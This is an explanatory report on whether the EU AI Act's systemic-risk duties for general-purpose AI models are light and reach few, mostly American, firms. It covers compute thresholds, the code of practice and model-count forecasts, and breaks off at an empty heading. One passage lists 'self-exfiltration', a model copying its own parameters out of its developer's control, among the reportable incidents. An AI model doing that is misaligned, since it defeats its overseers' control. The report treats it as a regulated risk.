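# Do the EU's systemic-risk AI rules place light duties on a handful of firms?

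## The AI Act's systemic-risk rules and the code of practice

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56, concerns the models on which companies build such products. It places some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model and extra safety duties on developers of the most capable ones. The Act calls these most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk"; this report calls them systemic-risk models. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet the chapter's duties.

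Defenders of the rules have argued that they bind only a few companies, that most of those companies are American, and that the duties mainly write down what the companies had already promised. Each of these three claims could be true or false regardless of the others. The White House commitments are eight voluntary promises on AI safety, security and trust that companies first made to the US government in July 2023. The Seoul commitments, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are voluntary promises that 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and that others accepted later.

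### General-purpose models and training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that results from training. It turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Adding other components, such as a user interface, makes it part of an AI system. Under the Act, a model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and others can build it into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

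This definition contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. According to the Commission's answers to developers' questions, it normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The figure is only a guide, since a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and a broadly capable model below it may still count.

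The operations in question are the additions and multiplications that a developer's computers carry out during training, and their total is the model's training compute. (The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation.) Developers can estimate it from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and their actual speed, or from the design of the model. For language models a common rule of thumb is:

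training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10^25 operations. In late 2024 an earlier edition of the European Commission's *General FAQ* put the cost of training a model of that size at tens of millions of euros.

The count of training compute is cumulative, since the European Commission regards everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. Compute the developer uses to generate artificial training data also counts, unless the data are publicly accessible, but the compute used to train the data-generating model does not. Training compute measures effort and does not directly measure what a model can do. It is useful to legislators because developers have to plan it, so they know roughly what a model's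 total will be before training is complete.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must affect the EU market significantly, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security and fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale. Examples in the Commission's late-2024 answers include easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale disinformation.

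The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk. A model qualifies if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission interprets as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on criteria such as the number of users, scalability and the model's access to tools. Designation is meant to cover models that need less compute but could do comparable damage.

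The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. This avoids having to measure every new model against the frontier, which would be slow and easy to dispute. The threshold is a hundred times the guide figure for general-purpose models. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes that necessary.

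A developer estimates the training compute before it starts a large training run. It must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes 10^25 operations or the developer knows that it will. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, it can designate the model anyway, according to Article 52 in *Chapter V*, an online copy of the rules from the law firm Hannes Snellman.

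The developer can use its notice to rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may argue that the model does not match the most advanced models despite the compute, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The duties apply while the Commission decides. They end when the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the argument. If it rejects the argument, they count from the moment the model crossed the threshold. Good safeguards are generally no ground for rebuttal, because the Commission considers whether the model would pose systemic risk without them. As the most advanced models improve, the developer of a model just above 10^25 operations should find it easier to rebut the presumption, even if the threshold stays the same.

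The Commission does not expect developers of models below the compute threshold to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated the model. The legal test is therefore capability, but most cases depend on whether the model reaches the threshold.

The duties fall on the model's "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider of a systemic-risk model is a covered developer. Free releases count as well as paid ones, and so does internal use if it is essential to a service for customers in the EU. Article 2 applies to providers in third countries as well as European ones, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The Act does not cover models that serve only scientific research.

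A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier cannot know or estimate its compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission says few modifications currently reach this level, but it expects the number to grow.

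All of these readings come from guidelines that are not legally binding, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Two levels of duty

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties of every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation for national authorities and for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. None of these duties requires a developer to make its model less dangerous.

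Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. A company that gives away such a model has the same obligations as one that sells access, although it can do much less about misuse once others have a copy.

Covered developers have four further duties. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a non-profit's copy of the provision, lists them in its first paragraph. In plain words, a covered developer must:

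- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks that could come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay;
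- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The European Commission applies the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems to models as well. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission adds serious security breaches, including theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control.

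Article 55 is short and broadly worded. It does not set a minimum number of tests or a level of acceptable risk, and it does not define "adequate" security. Readers cannot tell from the Act alone whether the duties are light or heavy, and developers have to look at the code of practice to learn what would satisfy them.

### What the code is, and what signing it does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to every developer of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", in the words of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

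Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, rather than its officials or the companies. They chaired working groups and worked through submissions from about a thousand participants. Nine of them put their names to the safety chapter, which *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) presents as the work of three groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. The vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

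Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind them either way. A signatory can cite its adherence to the code as evidence that it complies. A company that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and explain to the Commission why they are adequate. A company can also sign only part of the code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Because the Commission has accepted the code as adequate, the code is probably a benchmark even for companies that reject it.

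The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods of proving compliance would give them. The AI Office also undertook that, until 2 August 2026, it would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and help it towards full compliance. The Commission said in its late-2024 answers that it should take commitments under the code into account when setting the amount of a fine. Any developer of a general-purpose model may sign, including one with no systemic-risk model, so a signatory is not necessarily covered by the systemic-risk rules.

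Signing the code does not give a developer a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act, as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, states in its preamble. Under EU product law, developers gain that presumption by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Authorities then presume that the developer complies with whatever the standard covers. The same amending law removed the Commission's power, held since 2024, to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. A code can still receive a published assessment of whether it is adequate, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have already confirmed that this one is.

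The European Commission says it will consider formal updates to the code of practice at least every two years, so what a signatory has to do may become more or less demanding even if Article 55 stays the same.

### The timetable, and what the 2026 amendments left alone

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
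| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement begins, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

For the first year, the duties were law, but the Commission could not fine anyone for neglecting them. The last date can also apply to newer products, because the Commission counts all versions that a developer derives from one large training run as a single model, whatever their names. A product released in late 2026 may still get the extra time if an earlier version of the same model was on the market before August 2025. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a product qualifies, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

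According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement was due to start. It postponed an important part of the AI Act, but that part concerns "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category of products for sensitive uses such as recruitment, law enforcement and medical devices. Developers of those systems now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, depending on the type of system.

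The omnibus left the systemic-risk rules unchanged. Its list of amendments goes from Article 50 directly to Article 56, skipping the classification rules and duties in Articles 51 to 55. It also kept the dates of August 2025 for the duties and August 2027 for older models. But it requires adequate resources for the AI Office, which supervises the rules, and widens the Office's exclusive authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models. Some covered developers therefore now answer to the Office for their products as well as the underlying models.

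## Who made the claim, and what exactly they said

### An argument against delay

*EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) gave the fullest version of the argument that the safety duties are narrow and familiar. It appeared on 10 July 2025, a few hours before the Commission published the code. Laura Caroli had worked for ten years for Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, and had since joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Risto Uuk was head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which took part in drafting the code. Both knew the rules well and wanted them to apply on time.

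They wrote that only "a handful of companies", those with systemic-risk models, would face the strictest rules. They added that many of these companies already followed the Seoul commitments and had published safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. A safety framework sets out how a company assesses severe risks and at what point it will act on them. They reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had acknowledged at the summit that the code largely matched the industry's best practices. They concluded that the rules "reflect what many companies already do".

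This wording is cautious. Caroli and Uuk took the published frameworks as a sign of "progress toward AI Act compliance", not full compliance, and referred to "many companies", not all. They cited the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, and they did not say which countries the covered developers come from. They thought any gaps in companies' frameworks were mainly in transparency and copyright.

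The article replied to calls for delay. In the ten days before it appeared, 33 start-up founders and investors had called the code "incomplete", and the heads of 46 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), the letters were part of a wider dispute about European competitiveness. In a 2024 report for the EU, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had listed the AI Act among "onerous" barriers to innovation.

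The number of covered developers matters because a pause would bring little relief to start-ups if the strictest duties fall on a few large developers that have already done much of the work. It would mostly help large developers that have not prepared, and Caroli and Uuk warned that it would penalise those that had.

But this addresses only part of what the company heads had asked for. They also wanted a pause for high-risk AI systems and for the duties that fall on every developer of a general-purpose model. Caroli and Uuk could not argue that few companies had those general-purpose duties, so they argued that the duties were feasible. Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, a French company that develops general-purpose models, was one of the 46 company heads. The delay that the EU granted in 2026 covered only the high-risk systems.

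### The industry body's reported admission

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members are six leading AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies would have to follow the safety chapter, so an admission from them that it requires little new would be stronger evidence than the same claim from supporters of the rules. But Caroli and Uuk did not quote the Forum or name a speaker, and it is unclear from the Forum's own documents whether it said this.

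The Forum held an event in Paris on 11 February 2025, during the summit. Frontier Model Forum's *Securing the Future of AI* (2025), the notice for the event, states that there was "little consensus" on how to structure and implement frameworks for AI safety and security. The organisers had some reason to stress disagreement, because they were advertising a discussion about aligning such frameworks. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the same event as a discussion of the core components of safety frameworks and of steps towards global standards. It names ten panellists but does not mention the EU code. One of the panellists may well have made the remark about the EU rules, or someone else from the Forum may have made it elsewhere at the summit.

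The Frontier Model Forum also did not express such a view in the title of any publication. Its *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, has no title about the code, and all five public comments listed there respond to American authorities.

The drafters issued the code's second draft on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and the third in March 2025. Anything the Forum said in February therefore concerned a draft that they later revised twice. The revisions need not weaken the point, because Caroli and Uuk thought the drafters had "substantially weakened" the code along the way. A company that found an earlier, stricter version familiar would probably have found the final one familiar too.

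The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 writing on safety frameworks supports a more modest conclusion. In April, the Forum described growing consensus on the frameworks' high-level structure but "significant variation in how they are implemented". By then, 12 developers had published a framework, while 16 companies had promised one in Seoul.

Two later reports by the Frontier Model Forum show where the companies' practices differ from the code. In June, *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* described an emerging consensus that such frameworks should cover three kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour by models. The code also requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, which is not on the Forum's list. In August, *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* called the field of outside assessment "relatively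 nascent" and said members use outside assessors where appropriate, with no prescribed standards. The code generally requires tests by independent external evaluators.

The Forum's own words support the view that the code and the companies' frameworks have the same general structure. They do not show that companies already met the code's detailed requirements. Caroli and Uuk are the only source for the stronger admission.

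### "A handful" and "5 to 15"

The European Commission had used the word "handful" before them, in answers published in late 2024. It wrote that a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models at the time, "although this may also change over time". It gave no number and named no companies. Critics of the drafting process used similar language. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote of "a small number of leading AI companies" in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, where they complained that some of those companies had too much influence over the text.

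The expert chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter wrote that they had drafted it "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, and that they had repeatedly told the AI Office so. Their statement accompanies the text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the chapter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They based the assumption on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is tied to the most advanced models. By that definition, the group should stay small however many companies build large models, because only a few can be at the frontier at once.

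They did not predict that the number would stay in that range. When EU legislators adopted the threshold of 10^25 operations, it caught a handful of models. The chairs expected it to catch many more within a few years, including models well behind the frontier. The Commission therefore had to act if the rules were to reach only the companies that the chairs had in mind. They asked it to use the tools it had:

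- update the compute threshold;
- give developers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption;
- look into thresholds based on something other than compute, such as capabilities;
- announce enforcement priorities that confine the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

"Five to 15" is therefore a conditional design assumption, and anyone who cites it as a count omits the condition. Within a week of the code's publication, Lisa Soder and Ema Prović (2025) pointed out in *From Code to Compliance* that the intended number of developers was 5 to 15, while an estimate put the number of models already exceeding the threshold at about 33. The two figures are not directly comparable because one developer can have several such models. Prović worked at the AI Office, but both wrote in a personal capacity.

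Campos said in an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that the chairs had publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10^26 operations. A year later the Commission had not raised it, but had explained how developers can contest the presumption, which meets at least part of one of the chairs' requests.

The condition also affects how heavy the duties are. The chairs wrote the chapter with a few of the world's most advanced developers in mind, and presumably based the duties on what such companies could manage. A smaller company that crosses the threshold would have the same duties but fewer people to carry them out. The text partly allows for this, because small and medium-sized companies may use simpler ways of complying and may be exempt from some reporting.

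### American companies, mostly by implication

The idea that the rules bind mostly American companies is harder to attribute to anyone in particular. Defenders of the rules implied it more often than they said it, mainly through their choice of examples. In Future of Life Institute's copy of the chairs' statement, the three models that illustrate the category are OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Campos listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI among the important companies that had signed the code. All of these companies are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. But Soder and Prović also named Mistral as a signatory, and a list of the best-known companies is little evidence about the rest.

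American companies do appear by name in the debate, but usually as opponents of the rules. Caroli and Uuk wrote that criticism from "US tech companies" had helped delay the code, and Nemitz and Oueslati discussed US companies as lobbyists.

Defenders of the rules may have had a political reason not to say openly that the strictest ones fall mainly on American companies. Saying so might reassure a start-up in Berlin or Paris, but it would also help the American officials who accused the EU of targeting their companies. Chatham House noted in August 2025 that the US Commerce Secretary was speaking of the EU's "attack on our tech companies" and had not ruled out further talks about it. This motive is a guess, since no defender of the rules gave it.

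Benifei, Caroli's former employer, used different arguments. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes a statement in which he stressed that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft. At a summit in India in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026), he presented the code as an alternative to detailed legislation and described it as the work of civil society, academics and developers of various sizes. This is a case for the code as a fair way to make rules, and it would hold even if the duties were new and applied to many companies.

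### Supporters who expected the code to change practice

Others welcomed the safety chapter for almost the opposite reason. In July 2025, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, described it as a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". It based this on outside assessments of AI companies. Almost none of the companies appeared to have defined how much risk they would accept, which left them free to decide when a model was ready for release. In one review, fewer than half reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

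Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the drafts, reached a similar view two days after the code came out. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), he predicted that the code would probably shift companies towards safer practices. He wrote that no company's framework fully covered the four risks that the code requires every company it covers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's framework left out manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies also tended to measure only what a model could do, whereas the code asks them to estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be.

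Papadatos predicted that companies would adopt the code, partly because he thought it gave them a presumption of conformity with the Act. EU legislators have since stated that it does not, but most of the large American developers signed anyway.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because they often compare different things. Papadatos himself wrote that the framework the code requires is similar to the ones companies already had, and that its Model Report, which covers a model's risks and safeguards, resembles the "model cards" they already published. Soder and Prović saw the difference in how the duties work rather than in their subject matter. They thought the code would mainly "formalise and add legal weight to emerging international norms", in which they included the Seoul commitments. But they also found it more prescriptive than those norms, since it fixes which risks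 a company must test for, when it must test and how it must document the results. The code's headings therefore mostly repeat what came before, although the instructions under them contain much that is new.

The sources disagree more sharply about how the code compares with existing practice. Caroli and Uuk reported that it largely corresponded to "industry best practices", while CSET called its measures "significantly more rigorous and comprehensive than current best practices". An observation by Campos, whose organisation SaferAI rates companies' safety frameworks, explains most of the difference. He said that companies had been "cherry picking", with each adopting some good practices and skipping others, and none better than the rest on every point. A code that combined the best practice on each point could therefore contain mostly familiar measures and still require every company to do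 more than it was doing.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* supports the first half of this claim. It matches individual measures in the code's third draft with relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. The researchers were looking for precedents and stated that their work did not indicate that any company complied.

Campos also assessed each commitment in the final code. He thought the rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable were close to what companies already did, except that the limits now had to be measurable. He expected much larger changes from the duty to estimate the level of risk, which some companies had probably done internally but none had done in public. He also thought the security requirement was a big step, because developers must protect a model's parameters from their own employees and every other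 attacker except states. Combining the best practices of each company would not have been enough to meet requirements like these.

### Three statements to test

The argument that the rules are narrow and familiar contains three statements, and each needs its own evidence.

*The duties reach few firms.* A handful suggests about five, but the chairs' upper figure of about 15 companies with systemic-risk models on the EU market is a fairer test. A higher number of covered developers would count against the statement. A steep rise in that number while the Commission left the scope unchanged would also count against it, because the chairs' assumption would then have failed. Counting models above the compute threshold is not enough to test the statement, because one company may own several and a developer may successfully contest the presumption. Counting signatories is not enough either, because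 some may have no systemic-risk model.

*Those firms are mostly American.* This is true if more than half of the covered developers, or their parent companies, are headquartered in the United States. The claim is about companies, so the fame of American models and their share of users don't affect whether it is true. It could become false without any American company leaving the market, if enough developers from China, Europe and elsewhere crossed the threshold.

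The claim that the duties mainly repeat existing promises holds only if most of what the safety chapter requires already appears, in about the same strength, in the Seoul or White House commitments. Measures with no counterpart there would count against the claim, as would measures that set a deadline, a method or a recipient where a company had promised only something general. A duty can repeat a promise and still mean new work, for instance if a company promised outside testing but never arranged it. Such cases would count against Caroli and Uuk's conclusion that the rules reflect what many companies already do. Even where a duty repeats a promise word for word, the penalties differ, because breaking the promise could at most damage a company's reputation, while breaching the Act can bring a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

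## How many firms are covered, and where they are based

Whether the systemic-risk rules reach few firms depends on how many companies have systemic-risk models on the EU market. No official source gives that number, so outsiders have to work it out from estimates of how much compute each model took. Arguments about the rules' reach draw on three different counts, covering models, their developers and signatories to the code of practice. By mid-2025, researchers had identified 33 models above the threshold of 10^25 operations, made by 12 companies. By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code and one more had signed only its safety chapter.

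### The models above 10^25 operations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, keeps a public list of these models. Its researchers searched recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They examined the releases of seven developers with enough hardware for very large training runs and looked more briefly at those of other developers. Of the 33 models they found, eight came from OpenAI, six from Google and five from Anthropic.

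Most developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI could calculate it where a developer had disclosed a model's size and training data, or its hardware and training time. For many other models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models whose compute was known, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to misclassify a model near the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the threshold. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

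The list may overstate the compute used to train some models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Epoch AI labelled its figures for all five listed Claude models "low-precision" or "speculative". Even if the true figures were half as large, four of the five would still exceed 10^25.

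A greater weakness is that the list stops in mid-2025. It includes no models released in 2026, so any current figure has to come from a forecast.

### A forecast to the end of 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of each year through 2028. It came out in April 2025, three months before the code. Iyngkarran Kumar worked at the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

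Kumar and Manning began with the total compute the world would devote to AI. Historical data suggested that this was growing 6.3-fold a year, while a more detailed analysis by another researcher gave 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a median of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments and running models for users.

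Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest fairly consistently took about 90% of the compute, and models in the next factor of ten took most of the rest. They also had to assume the largest model's share of the year's training compute, which they varied between 5% and 50%. A small share implies that many developers could train a model of nearly that size. They filled each size range with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

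The table gives their median results. The first two rows show all models released up to the end of the year. The last row shows only new models, because they are measured against the largest training run, which keeps changing.

| Models covered | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations, running total | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 operations, running total | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
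| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run, new that year | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The ranges around these medians are wide. The 90% interval for the number of models above 10^25 operations is 51 to 119 at the end of 2026 and 103 to 306 at the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the observed numbers all fell within their intervals. This is a weak test, because they had used data from the same years to build the model. The 2024 result is better evidence, because they used that year's data only to set the size of its largest training run. Their median estimate for 2024 was 23 models, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had counted. They acknowledged that some of their assumptions about later years rested on only six data points.

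A second forecast gave similar numbers for the higher threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts use the same database, so they are only partly independent. Both teams concluded that a fixed threshold catches more models every year and that regulators must either prepare for this or narrow the scope.

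### Why the forecast differs from the number of regulated models

Kumar and Manning warned that their totals might overstate the number of models subject to the AI Act. Some models are available only outside the EU, such as in China, so the Act does not apply to them. The rules might also discourage companies from releasing large models in the EU. Kumar and Manning thought models on the market before August 2025 might be exempt, but the Act requires those models to comply by August 2027. The totals are also cumulative, so they include models that developers have since withdrawn.

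The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) resolved most of the doubt about whether models that generate images or video count as general-purpose. Large ones normally do, because they can produce a wide range of visual material, but the Commission excludes those with a narrow task, such as sharpening images or filling in damaged parts. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list generate video: OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the Act presumes that these three pose systemic risk.

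The totals could also be too low. The underlying database contains only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited, expensive to train or widely used. This makes little difference near the frontier, because almost any model of that size meets at least one criterion, but it will matter more for the 10^25 threshold as the frontier moves further above it. Kumar and Manning also pointed out that the duties might extend to companies that modify a model, which their forecast did not count.

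### When a company that modifies a model becomes a covered developer

Many European businesses build on models that others have trained, so a broad rule on modification could cover far more companies than just the original developers. The Commission chose a narrow rule, with a threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original model. The law firm Freshfields explains that when a modification uses more than this, the Commission assumes the company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that companies making only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened".

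Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model becomes a covered developer only after using a third of the compute that went into the original. Epoch AI puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model that anyone can download and adapt, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A company that modified it would be covered only after using about 1.3 × 10^25 operations of its own, which is more than the Act's threshold for an entirely new model. Kumar and Manning gave the example of a company that adds software around a model before offering it as an application. This requires no further training, so the company would not be covered under the test.

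When the original model's compute is unknown, the limit for modifiers is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, however large the original was. If the original took 10^26 operations, that is a tenth of the limit that would have applied had the developer disclosed the figure. Secrecy by large developers can therefore bring smaller companies under the rules. But a training run at even this lower limit costs millions of euros, so modifiers probably add few companies to the total for now.

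### What a different threshold would catch

The rising totals have led to proposals for a higher or moving threshold. The chairs of the safety chapter suggested 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. That threshold would rise as the largest training runs grow, so the number of models covered would stay about the same.

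Their median forecasts imply roughly 48 new models above 10^25 operations in 2028 alone and 34 above 10^26, while the moving rule would catch about 15. Raising the threshold tenfold would thus delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years, whereas the moving rule would largely prevent it. Even the moving rule's 2028 count is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 35 models.

Applying the same three rules to Epoch AI's list shows which companies would drop out. Epoch AI gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, all at or above 10^25. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, exceed 10^26. If Grok-3 had the largest training run, the moving rule covers models above 4.6 × 10^25. Six models exceed that threshold, and they come from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The eight models without a numerical estimate all belong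 to Google or OpenAI.

Either change would therefore have removed every company outside the United States from the mid-2025 list, leaving a smaller and entirely American group.

### Frontier models that need less compute

A higher threshold could also miss some of the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released internal data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more capability out of the same compute.

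In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's main training run. It is therefore roughly comparable with the EU's count, which also covers later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" allows for the largest Claude models having used more. If they did, a threshold of 10^26 would still cover Anthropic, but only for those models, and it could release others near the frontier without the safety duties.

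IT之家 reported that McCandlish drew a similar conclusion about regulation, saying that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss fairly capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. Companies rarely ask for rules that would cover more of their own products, which gives the argument some weight, although it also makes Anthropic look efficient.

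The moving rule has the same weakness. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that two models will exceed 10^27 operations by the end of 2026. If that is right, its threshold would be above 10^26, and most of the year's Claude models would fall below it. The Commission could designate such models based on their capabilities, but it would have to assess each one, which the compute threshold was supposed to avoid. If algorithms keep improving, some frontier models may eventually need fewer than 10^25 operations.

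### What the Commission has done about the scope

The Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation, but the figure was still 10^25 in the official text of late July 2026. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, has advised the AI Office since 2025 on how to categorise models. It has also published six reports relevant to how the Act regulates them, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*.

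Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published a list or announced that it had accepted any developer's argument against the presumption.

This silence makes it harder to establish how many developers are covered. The highest estimates for Aramco, Huawei and Inflection AI on Epoch AI's list were each about 10^25 operations, far below those for the largest models. Companies in that position have the best chance of showing that their models do not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission had privately accepted such an argument from one of them, outside counts would still include that company.

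### The companies behind the models

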